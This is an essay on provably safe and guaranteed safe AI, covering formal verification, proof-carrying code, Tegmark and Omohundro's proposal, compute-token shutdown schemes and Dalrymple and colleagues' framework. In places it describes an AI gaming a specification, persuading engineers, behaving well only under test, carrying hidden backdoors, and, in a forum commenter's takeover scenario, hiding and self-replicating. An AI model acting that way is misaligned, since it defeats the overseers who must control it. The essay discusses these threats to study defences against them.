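# Provably safe AI and the transition from unverified legacy systems

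## What a formal proof of safety does and does not establish

Provably safe AI is a research programme that aims for mathematical proofs that AI systems, and the software, hardware and institutions around them, meet requirements humans have chosen. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed it in *Provably safe systems* as a way to keep control of AI more capable than people. Guaranteed safe AI, a wider family of approaches that took shape in 2024, aims for a quantitative safety guarantee relative to a mathematical model of the world.

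Very little in use today meets either standard. Banks, hospitals and power grids run largely on legacy systems, meaning software, hardware and infrastructure that nobody designed with proof in mind. Advocates of provably safe AI expect a dangerous transition period, when AI can attack legacy systems at scale but their owners have not yet replaced or shielded them. They concede that this period may bring great hardship. How much of the danger proofs could remove depends on what a proof establishes, which is less than the word "safe" suggests.

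### A proof is about a model

Formal verification means using a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated specification. Computer scientists have worked on it since at least the 1960s. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as showing that M satisfies φ, where M is a formal description of what a system does and φ, the specification, is a formal statement of what it should do. The implementation is the code as compiled and loaded onto a particular chip. Because M is only a description of the implementation, the paper claims correctness for a verified system only "at the level of abstraction that it is presented".

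Specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof of this would be valid. The specification should also have required that the output contain the same items as the input.

Testing runs the implementation itself, but only on the inputs somebody tries. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Unless the tests cover every input, they can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none. A proof covers every input, including the odd ones an attacker picks because nobody thought of them. But it applies to a model of the system, not the implementation itself, so engineers who verify a system still test it.

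The tools differ mainly in how much work they leave to people. A model checker takes a property and a description of a system as states and transitions, then explores the system's possible behaviours automatically. It either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that breaks the property. The number of states multiplies with each component an engineer adds, which makes larger systems difficult to check.

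Automatic solvers such as Microsoft's Z3 work on logical formulas. An engineer asks the solver to find values that would violate a property, and if the solver establishes that no such values exist, the property holds. The solver may take too long to be practical on hard formulas.

A proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle lets a person or an AI write out the argument in steps, and it rejects any step that does not follow. Proof assistants can handle infinitely many states and deep mathematics, but they usually require far more labour.

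All these proofs take some things for granted, which are collectively called the trusted base. It includes the proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. It normally also includes the specification, the compiler that turns source code into machine code, the hardware, and the proof's assumptions about the environment. An error in any of these can cause a verified system to fail even if the proof has no mistakes.

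### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking a proof requires going through it line by line, but finding one requires searching among candidate strings, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a proof system whose checker takes 300 lines of Python. It can check any proof in the standard foundations of mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length.

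Splitting a proof into parts greatly shrinks the search for it. If a proof of length 2n splits into two independent halves, the search covers 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million instead of about a trillion. This is one reason programs built from small, separate parts are much easier to verify than tangled ones.

The validity of a proof does not depend on who found it or how. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applies this principle in proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof of its safety and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. In the paper, the recipient is an operating-system kernel, the core program with access to all of a computer's memory, and the senders are untrusted users who want to run small programs inside it.

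The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a procedure that works backwards through machine code and builds one logical formula. If the formula is true, no instruction touches memory it should not. The sender applies the procedure to the code, proves the resulting formula, and sends the code and proof together. The kernel then applies the same procedure to the code it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. If somebody altered the code on the way, the formula will normally have changed and the proof will fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is safe too. Once the proof passes, the program can run as often as needed without further safety checks.

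One of their examples is a seven-instruction program that adds one to a number in a kernel table if the tag stored beside the number is not zero. Its formula amounts to the claim that, for every address and memory state the kernel may hand over, the program may read the tag and the number, and may write the number if the tag is not zero. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

Necula and Lee then wrote four packet filters, each 8 to 47 instructions long. Packet filters are small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Their theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it could do so without help. The checker, about five pages of C code, took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check one, thousands of times less. The filters also ran about ten times faster than filters under the usual interpreter, which repeats its safety checks on every packet.

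According to Necula's follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, the recipient needs to trust only the soundness of the safety policy and the program that checks the proof. The recipient doesn't need to trust the compiler because the proof is about the machine code itself, so a compiler error would make the proof fail.

The guarantee is still modest. The policy for the filters covered only memory access and termination, so a filter that discarded every packet would have passed. The description of the processor left out its cache and timing, so the proof offers no protection against a program that leaks information through how long its operations take. The proof searches that took seconds were for very small programs without loops. For a program with a loop, somebody has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Necula and Lee called their prover a toy, had to add facts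 of arithmetic when it could not complete a proof, and named automating the search for proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

People who doubt that software can be verified often cite the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops on that input.

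Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to almost everything one would want to know about a program. Take any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether it has that property. (Properties of the program's text, such as its length, are exempt.)

A verifier that always finishes and never certifies a program lacking a given property must fail to certify some programs that have it. For any such verifier, one can write a program R that runs the verifier on R's own text. If the verifier certifies R, R goes on to behave like a program that lacks the property. Otherwise, R behaves like a program that has it. Certifying R would be an error, so the verifier does not certify it, and R therefore has the property. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses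 a version of this argument that suits safety well.

Rejecting some safe programs is a drawback in a verifier, but it does not make the verifier unsafe, a point that the popular reading of Rice's theorem misses. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), for instance, applies the theorem to attempts to verify "aligned" behaviour in AI systems and concludes that their guarantees can never be total. That is right about a tool that has to rule on every program anyone submits. But the theorem does not imply that a given program has no proof, or that engineers cannot write programs for which proofs exist and can be found. If they cannot prove a draft safe, they can discard it and write another.

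Advocates of provably safe AI make this reply. The practice is called design for verifiability, which means building a system so that its safety can be proved, rather than trying to prove things about an arbitrary existing system. The packet filters are a small example. The halting problem is unsolvable in general, but it is trivial for these filters because their safety policy allowed only forward jumps, so a filter of 47 instructions stops after at most 47 steps.

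Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same point about AI. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies a given standard for its outputs. But they argue that infinitely many systems that provably satisfy the standard can be built from a finite set of components that do, using only operations that preserve the guarantee. They also show that the guarantee is easy to lose. A simple neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If it instead runs in a loop until it produces a stop signal, as an AI agent might, it is not guaranteed to stop unless the designer limits the number of steps.

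Checking every state of a real computer's finite memory would get around the theorems in principle, but it is impractical. Melo and colleagues note that a single megabit of memory already has about 2 to the power of a million states.

Safety is harder to prove for a system that rewrites itself. In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that one fixed, finite system can be certified in principle. He then uses Rice's theorem to argue that, under broad conditions, no algorithm can determine for every system whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

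The conclusion seems stronger than the theorem supports. A fixed outside checker could reject any modification that comes without a proof that the new version still has the property, and this would not require a procedure that works for all systems. Gumbau Mezquita counts such arrangements as sacrifices, and he has a point, since the system must forgo every improvement that nobody manages to prove safe. The size of the sacrifice depends on the design, and computability theory does not determine it.

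### A valid proof about the wrong machine

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Two numbers, `lo` and `hi`, mark the ends of the part still being searched, and each round computes the midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`.

Jon Bentley, who wrote about writing correct programs in the December 1983 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, gave a proof for a version of this program in his book *Programming Pearls*. Proofs of binary search rest on the invariant that if the item is in the list, it lies between lo and hi. The invariant holds at the start, every round preserves it, and every round shrinks the range, so the search must end with the right answer. One step requires the midpoint to lie between lo and hi, which is obvious for mathematical integers.

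A 32-bit integer in most programming languages cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, their sum should be 3,500,000,000, but it wraps around by 2³² to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the program tries to read an element at a negative position.

The fault surfaced in practice in Java's standard library, where Joshua Bloch had written the binary search with the same line in it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recalled that the fault was there for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The bug report, dated 11 May 2004, is still in the records of OpenJDK (2004), the open-source Java project. The reporter had searched an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes for the value in its last position. The first five midpoints were correct. In the sixth round, lo was 1,065,625,000 and hi was 1,099,999,999, so their sum exceeded the limit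 and the program stopped with an error at position −1,064,671,149.

Testing had also missed the bug, because it occurs only with arrays of more than about a billion elements, which were hardly conceivable in the 1980s. It is still awkward to test for. In *Big.java*, the Java project's test file for this bug, Buchholz writes that a proper test takes too much memory and suggests 25 gigabytes for anyone who wants to try.

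The fix is to compute `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, which never leaves the range. Bloch also offered a fix for C and C++, but he had to correct it in 2008 because it relied on an overflow whose result the C standard leaves undefined. He concluded that it is "not sufficient merely to prove a program correct".

*A Survey of Binary Search* records that programmers have since argued over whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. The answer hardly affects what proofs establish. Bentley's argument was valid, but it wrongly modeled the machine as having unbounded integers. Although he wrote it for human readers, a mechanical proof checker using the same model would also have accepted it.

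With a more accurate model of arithmetic, the checker would have caught the mistake. Necula and Lee defined addition modulo 2⁶⁴, as the processor performs it, and their system required evidence that a number fits in a register before accepting that adding 8 and then subtracting 8 restores it. Under similar 32-bit rules, the step showing that the midpoint lies between lo and hi cannot be proved. The engineer would have had to change the line or add an explicit condition that the array holds at most 2³⁰ elements, which anyone using the program could have seen.

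### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone in the debate over provably safe AI denies that proofs work in this sense. The disagreement is partly about whether the method that secures a packet filter extends to a trained neural network, or to harm in a physical world that no model captures completely. It is also about timing, because specifications and proofs have so far required a great deal of expert labour, and AI may make them easier to produce only after it has made attacks easier. Finally, it is about the systems not yet verified, which will be most of what people depend on for some years and which a proof about another system does not protect.

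## Tegmark and Omohundro's case for provably safe systems

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, wrote their 2023 paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Most research on making AGI safe tries to train neural networks to behave as people would like, an approach called alignment. Tegmark and Omohundro think this is useful but inadequate, partly because anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it to do harm. They want everything an AGI could use to do serious damage, from data centres to DNA synthesisers, to run only programs and carry out only actions that come with a proof of safety.

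### Why they want proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro expect every AGI to hack computers about as well as the best human hackers, and they assume that some AGIs will be malicious or have malicious owners. They point out that when Meta gave academics access to a powerful language model, somebody leaked it within a week. A capable attacker will probably find any flaw in a system, including flaws its designers never noticed.

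Training and testing don't solve this. AI companies tune their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which builds a model of what people prefer and uses it to adjust the network. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, an attacker can still find prompts that bring it out. Testing also can't establish that no such prompts remain.

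A proof rules out every attack its specification covers, however clever the attacker is, because no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. This is the programme's most attractive feature, since many other safeguards weaken as AI gets better at fooling evaluators and talking its way past guards. A smarter AI can still attack the proof's assumptions, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about hardware as well as software.

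Tegmark and Omohundro also make the stronger claim that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.

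A finite machine is either provably safe or open to attack, and showing this doesn't require Gödel's work. If a list of every state the machine can reach contains no unsafe state, the list is a proof of safety; otherwise, the path to an unsafe state is an attack. But a real computer has far too many states for anyone to check this way. Every safe machine has a proof of safety, but nobody may be able to find it, so a failed search for a proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

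*Provably Safe AI* (2023), a Bayesian Investor blog post reviewing the paper, makes a similar complaint. The reviewer accepts the conclusion only if the requirements are exactly the ones we need and the search for proofs has unlimited computing power. If the requirements are stricter than necessary, a system can fail them and still be harmless.

The remaining case is for a cautious policy of running only proved systems where a mistake could be catastrophic, since nobody can reliably tell which unproved systems are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this could be inconvenient and very expensive. They put the world's annual output at $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth spending $1 trillion, or $50 trillion.

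### How the parts fit together

The programme would extend proof-carrying code from small programs to nearly everything an AGI runs on or acts through. Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI discover the algorithm for each program, write the code, and prove that the code meets a specification, which people would write with AI's help. They would treat the AGI itself in the same way. A developer who wanted an AGI that never invents bioweapons would make that a formal requirement and run only versions proven to comply.

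They expect that such AGIs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They call this view controversial. Neural networks would still do the learning, because they are differentiable. A small change to a network's weights changes its error smoothly, so training can calculate which changes will reduce the error. A search through possible Python programs lacks this guidance. But once a network has learned something, Tegmark and Omohundro see no need to keep the knowledge in the network. A language model could write it out as ordinary code, or researchers could extract it through mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks. They concede that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code may have to be an AGI already, and by then it might be too late.

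Proof-carrying code offers little protection if an attacker can run other code on the same machine. Provably compliant hardware would prevent this by running only programs proved to meet specified requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro compare its guarantees to laws of physics, because software running on it would have no way to break them.

Such hardware operates under a provable contract, a set of rules that a secure chip checks before it allows a physical action. The idea comes from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction when preset conditions are met. For example, the contract for a DNA synthesis machine might require a licence-holder's cryptographic signature, a proof about the sequence, or both. The chip would let the machine start only if these passed its checks.

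People will sometimes need to change the rules. A provable meta-contract restricts how they can create or amend other contracts, for example by specifying a voting procedure or requiring every contract to comply with local law. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values.

An attacker with physical access to the machine could try to open it and bypass the chip. To prevent this, sensors would monitor temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and the chip would erase its cryptographic keys if they detected tampering. The device could then no longer authorise anything. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that anyone able to set off the sensors could disable the machine.

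The same hardware could limit how long, where and how fast an AI runs. A chip could check a program's expiry date against its own clock, or use a location sensor to check that the program is allowed to run there. To control speed, Tegmark and Omohundro borrow the physicist Anthony Aguirre's idea that chips should need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. If the tokens also expired quickly, nobody could hoard them, and the regulator could shut down every AI that relied on them by issuing no more, without needing access to the machines.

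The Bayesian Investor review questions how developers could train neural networks on hardware that runs only proved programs. A network has to run in order to learn, and it has no proof of safety while it is learning, so such hardware would seem to rule out training new networks. Developers might instead prove something about the training run, such as that no information about the network can get out except through the process that checks it for safety. But then they couldn't test a network that failed the check to find out what was wrong with it, and the reviewer thinks Tegmark and Omohundro understate this drawback.

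Tegmark and Omohundro propose converting systems in stages, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models, would come next, along with the factories and supply chains that produce them. Controlling the chips could also slow the development of the most advanced AI.

### The bioterrorism scenario

Tegmark and Omohundro apply the scheme to a scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety described in 2023. In this scenario, a terrorist group uses an AGI to design the DNA and shell of a deadly virus and to plan the steps for making it. The group hires a chemistry lab to build the virus, releases it over a crowded area from AGI-controlled drones, and uses social media AGIs to spread its message after the attack.

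In their version, the group meets a check at every stage:

- **Buying chips.** Factories would not sell GPUs without provable safety checks.
- **Running an AI.** GPUs in data centres would not execute an AI program that lacked a safety certificate.
- **Designing the virus.** The biochemical design AI would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans.
- **Making it.** DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.
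- **Releasing it.** Drones would not fly without one either.
- **Spreading the message.** Social media accounts would need proof that a human was behind them, which would keep out armies of bots.

The attackers have to get through nearly all of these stages, so one working check can be enough to stop them even if some of the others fail, though the social media check comes too late to save anybody from the virus. The defence fails if attackers can go around all the checks, and a group that finds an old DNA synthesiser and a data centre outside the scheme has avoided several of them without defeating any.

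The checks also vary enormously in difficulty. A chip can verify a certificate, and a drone's contract can compare a flight path with a map, but "safe for humans" is much harder to specify. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gave an example from software. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, they would need to describe every system the program might reach, including the bugs nobody has found. The commenter thought that proving a piece of DNA harmless was essentially the same problem, but much harder.

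Tegmark and Omohundro don't claim to have a formal definition of harm to humans. They argue that easier requirements, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials, would already do a lot of good. In the virus scenario, this would mean relying at first on checks of who may use the chips, the synthesiser and the drones. This seems a reasonable start, but it falls far short of proving that the virus is harmless.

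### Using an AI that nobody trusts

The programme doesn't require building a trustworthy AI first. The AI takes the place of the untrusted users in Necula and Lee's system. It submits a program or plan with a proof, and a trusted checker accepts or rejects the submission.

Suppose engineers want an AI to write the software that controls the valves in a chemical plant. They specify that the pressure in a tank must stay below a limit, and they supply a mathematical description of how the valves affect the pressure. The AI returns a control program and a proof that the pressure will stay below the limit whatever readings the program receives. The engineers run the program only if every step of the proof passes a check. If their description of the plant is also right, the pressure will stay below the limit, even if the AI was trying to blow up the plant.

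The engineers have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the AI or even the proof. One of the main difficulties in AI safety is that nobody can inspect a large neural network and tell whether it is honest. This approach doesn't depend on the AI's honesty for anything the specification covers.

The AI's intentions matter a great deal for anything the specification doesn't cover. Many programs would satisfy the engineers' requirement, and the AI chooses which one to submit. A malicious AI could submit one that keeps the pressure down by venting toxic gas over the town. The specification therefore has to withstand a deliberate search for gaps, which is a much higher standard than a well-meaning programmer would require. The AI must also have no way to affect the plant except by submitting programs to the checker. If it can talk to the engineers, it might persuade them to change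 the limit.

Omohundro set out this approach in the comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post he wrote with Ben Goldhaber, and added that an AI unable to supply the proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification. If that is right, companies that skip the proofs will outcompete those that provide them, and companies will follow the rule only where somebody enforces it.

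### The plan of July 2024

Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote their post after a July 2024 discussion about how to put the programme into practice. They were working to a short timetable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had just argued that human-level AI was likely by 2027 and superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029.

Many people who take such dates seriously want to pause development of the most advanced AI. Goldhaber and Omohundro doubted that a pause would hold, because if the United States stopped, China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up. They also expected limits on open models to fail, since any group can release a model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner to take the model down.

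Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed instead to have detailed plans ready for a crisis. Societies tend to act on threats only after somebody gets hurt, and an AI-powered attack that brought down the power grid or the financial system would create a sudden demand for secure infrastructure. They cited the prediction market Manifold, which then gave a 29% chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026.

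They also described how things might go well. In 2025, groups interested in provable safety would further train Llama 4, Meta's next open model, to generate verified software and hardware. The new model would spread widely, and organisations would give it their existing code and documentation and get back fast, secure replacements with proofs of correctness. The world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Chipmakers would use the model to design verified chips, governments would sign treaties enforced by hardware, and GPUs would run only AI models with provable limits on how they could improve themselves.

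Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, but nobody has used it to rewrite the world's software, most of which remains unverified, and ordinary GPUs still run programs that carry no proof. Goldhaber and Omohundro called the full sequence a potential positive scenario rather than a forecast, and they dated only its first step, so the delay doesn't refute the programme. But it counts against the hope that a good enough tool would spread quickly on its own merits.

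One commenter thought that, even with powerful AI assistance, the work would take a Manhattan Project lasting at least 5 to 10 years. They accepted that AI could do most of the technical labour, and worried more about changing what programmers do and upgrading physical infrastructure. Omohundro answered that programmers would not have to learn formal verification, only realise that it was important and get AIs to do it. But he also suspected that the big shifts would not come until AI had caused disasters.

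The post's list of 14 projects is more down-to-earth. Goldhaber and Omohundro wanted to prepare for future AI tools rather than build large systems with the tools of 2024, on the theory that an AI might soon do in an afternoon what then took a team a year. Much of the list would therefore give those tools something to work with:

- better ways to write specifications, and a library of safety specifications that engineers could reuse and combine;
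- translation between formal languages, so that a programmer using the verification language Dafny could draw on theorems proved in Lean;
- formal versions of common methods in statistics and machine learning, with provable bounds on their behaviour;
- formal models of computer security, mechanical engineering and other engineering disciplines, as well as accurate simulations of particular systems.

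Other projects would show that the approach works. They include demonstrating that an attacker with specified abilities cannot push some system into an unsafe state, and building a provably unpickable mechanical lock, tamper-evident sensors and secure memory. Another is to build small networks with verified hardware and software throughout, which policymakers could inspect and adopt after a warning shot. The last two projects are a development process for guaranteed safe AI and work on industry standards and treaties.

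Omohundro said these projects should happen but was careful not to predict that they would. A supporter who had bet on the lock later put his chances of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project involving physical hardware to start within six months and none had.

### An AI that builds its own infrastructure

All these protections apply to infrastructure that people control. A commenter on the *Limitations on Formal Verification* post pointed out that an unaligned AGI might not need that infrastructure. He wrote that if he were an AGI and wanted to take over, he would set up in a hidden location, underground or off the planet, and let self-replicating machines build whatever he needed. He added that he would need decent robots to get started, but that robotics was improving too.

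Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He said he had designs for an end state that would guarantee peace and abundance, but they required every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure. He thought the period before that carried the greatest risk.

Omohundro suggested finding hidden AIs with a network of sensors that everybody could accept. People normally object to sensors on their territory because they can't tell what the sensors transmit. With provable hardware, each party could check a proof that a sensor would transmit only if it detected a specified situation, such as an undeclared data centre. Countries might then agree to inspections they would otherwise refuse. Omohundro added that he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

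The suggestion would help most against an AI that still needs a large supply of chips and electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Control of chip factories would help for the same reason. Neither would do much about chips sold before the controls began, or about an AI that could make its own. Verified infrastructure is still useful despite the objection, since an AI that has to start from nothing in a desert is less dangerous than one that can take over a power grid. But the guarantee covers the whole world only if the verified infrastructure is worldwide.

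In the comments on the July 2024 post, Omohundro described what such a world might look like. People would have total freedom as long as they did not harm one another or the infrastructure. The infrastructure would place absolute limits on the world's total computing power, on how much AIs could do on their own, and on uncontrolled self-improvement, nanotechnology and destructive economic competition.

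If everything runs under the same rules and the same proof checker, a mistake in either would affect everything, and there may be nothing outside the system to fall back on. Tegmark and Omohundro list a related open challenge, which is how to design a network of provable contracts that keeps working when an attacker has broken into some of its parts. This kind of redundancy would help with broken machines, but not if every machine were correctly enforcing a bad rule.

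### Is it an alternative to a pause?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist with experience of provable security in cryptography, objected to the comparison with a pause. He first asked whether anyone could formalise social systems and the properties we want them to have, given how little philosophers have settled about human values. Omohundro replied that the immediate problem was more basic, because voting, banking and communication were already vulnerable to AI-powered attacks and defences would need provably robust rules. For the longer term, he suggested formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, in which people can cast extra votes on an issue at a steeply rising price, so that society could be confident its machines implemented them correctly.

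Dai thought this was feasible but much less ambitious than he had expected from the post. Proving that a voting system counts votes correctly does not stop an AI from creating a bioweapon. He could not see how such a programme could be an alternative to pausing AI.

Omohundro answered that the modest projects came first because the ambitious ones depended on them. Nobody can fully trust a social contract to be carried out as specified unless the underlying hardware and software are secure. He also said that a pause would be great if it were possible. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for one, and he believed the letter had started a good discussion without slowing anything down. He thought a pause would gain a little time at best, and that people should use that time to work out how to implement provable safety.

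By this point the two men disagreed less about pausing than about whether the programme could succeed. Dai noted that cryptographers had taken decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler than "safe against AI-driven attacks", and asked whether any experts in formal methods thought the programme would soon be feasible. Another commenter argued that a pause does not have to be stable to be worth having, because fewer people would be working on dangerous AI even if the United States paused and China did not.

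Goldhaber and Omohundro expected a pause to fail because some country would defect. This objection also applies to much of the programme, since a country that would defect from a pause could, for the same reason, refuse to install hardware that blocks unproved programs. Their best reply is that provable hardware could make defection easier to detect and prevent, which would make a treaty more attractive. That may be true, but the same hardware could also enforce a pause.

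In practice, the programme might amount to a pause in AI progress. The Bayesian Investor reviewer guessed that if insurers demanded proofs of safety for advanced GPUs, progress would stop for roughly 1 to 10 years. The reviewer did not know whether the pause would end because developers found the proofs or because governments could no longer enforce the rule.

### Who would write the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to the regulation of medicines. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to convince experts at the Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards. Society would agree on standards for AI in a similar way, but enforcement would be automatic. The law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware ran only code with a proof of compliance. Developers would pay for the proofs,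 much as drug companies pay for clinical trials.

The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration makes the proposal seem a little safer than it is. The agency regulates one country, its experts can use their judgement, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard, enforced by hardware that makes violations physically impossible. They count it as an advantage that compliance would not depend on fear of a court, but the same hardware would also make it impossible to break an unjust rule.

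Such compulsory controls could also concentrate power. Under the token scheme, whoever issues the tokens can shut down every AI that relies on them. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI, the issuer would have power over all of them. A government could threaten to cut off its opponents, and criminals or a hostile AGI would have good reason to target the officials in charge.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognise much of this danger. They warn that small groups with too much power become targets for persuasion, bribery and blackmail. They also write that no amount of technical work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. As a remedy, they propose writing precise conditions into the contracts and controlling changes through meta-contracts. A meta-contract could require several countries to agree before anyone cuts off the supply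 of tokens.

This would make it harder for one official or one government to abuse the system. But a meta-contract can guarantee only that people follow a voting procedure. Somebody must still decide who gets a vote, and the countries and companies that build the hardware would be well placed to decide this in their own favour. Tegmark and Omohundro say that designing the contracts will take enormous social work, and they list governance among their open problems. Until somebody solves the governance problem, a government that distrusts the United States or China has little reason to install chips that either of them could switch off.

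## Guaranteed safe AI with a world model, a specification and a verifier

In the chemical plant example, the proof that the pressure will stay below its limit is only as reliable as the engineers' description of the valves. Valves wear out and operators make mistakes, so no description is exact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) treats this description as a separate component, the world model, which can also represent the engineers' uncertainty. The result is usually an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

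Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and David Dalrymple had realised at the Bletchley summit on AI safety that they were working on similar ideas. The paper groups their approaches with several others in a family called guaranteed safe AI, which includes provably safe AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas.

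### What evaluations leave out

AI companies mostly judge a model's safety by giving it a fixed set of test questions and asking skilled users, called red-teamers, to provoke bad behaviour. These methods find real faults, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also build a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) into a model and make it cryptographically hard for testers to find.

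In *Safeguarded AI*, his plan for a research programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) adds that users build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates far more situations than any tester can try. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) had already cited Go programs that play far better than any human but still have surprising weaknesses.

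Careful testing can produce an estimate of how often a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. A tester who wanted 95% confidence could claim only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles.

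The bigger problem is that the figure applies only if future roads resemble the test roads. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. An AI that is trying to deceive its evaluators may recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Widespread use of AI will also create new situations that nobody has tested.

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to develop as bridge building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI, unlike a bridge, might search for cases its designers overlooked. They also hope to lower costs. Developers have to repeat evaluations for each new AI, which tempts them to cut corners, but they could reuse a world model and a specification.

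### Three components and their levels

The world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then works out whether, or with what probability, the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a specification can cover only the AI's inputs and outputs. Engineers don't need a world model to require that an AI never open a valve by more than 10%, but they need a model of where the water goes to require that it never flood a town.

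Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it.

The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the designers' assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, such as a neural network that predicts traffic. Levels 2 and 3 use probabilistic models of cause and effect, such as an epidemic model in which contact causes infection. At level 2, a machine generates the models, and people test whether the machine gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts fully audit the models.

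Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, meaning that it allows everything physics allows. Level 5 again has no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world. This could be true of a limit on the length of a program's output, but not of a rule against flooding. Designers can mix levels within a system, for example by using a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

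Specifications are graded from level 0 to level 7. At level 0 there is no specification, and at level 1 a panel of people judges safety by intuition. At level 2, the rule is in ordinary language, such as "do no harm", and a black-box AI interprets it. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as keeping two drones at least ten metres apart. At level 4, the rules are formal but rely on neural networks to recognise things like people. At level 5, an AI assembles the specification from parts that humans have audited, and at level 6, humans write a comprehensive specification by hand. Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.

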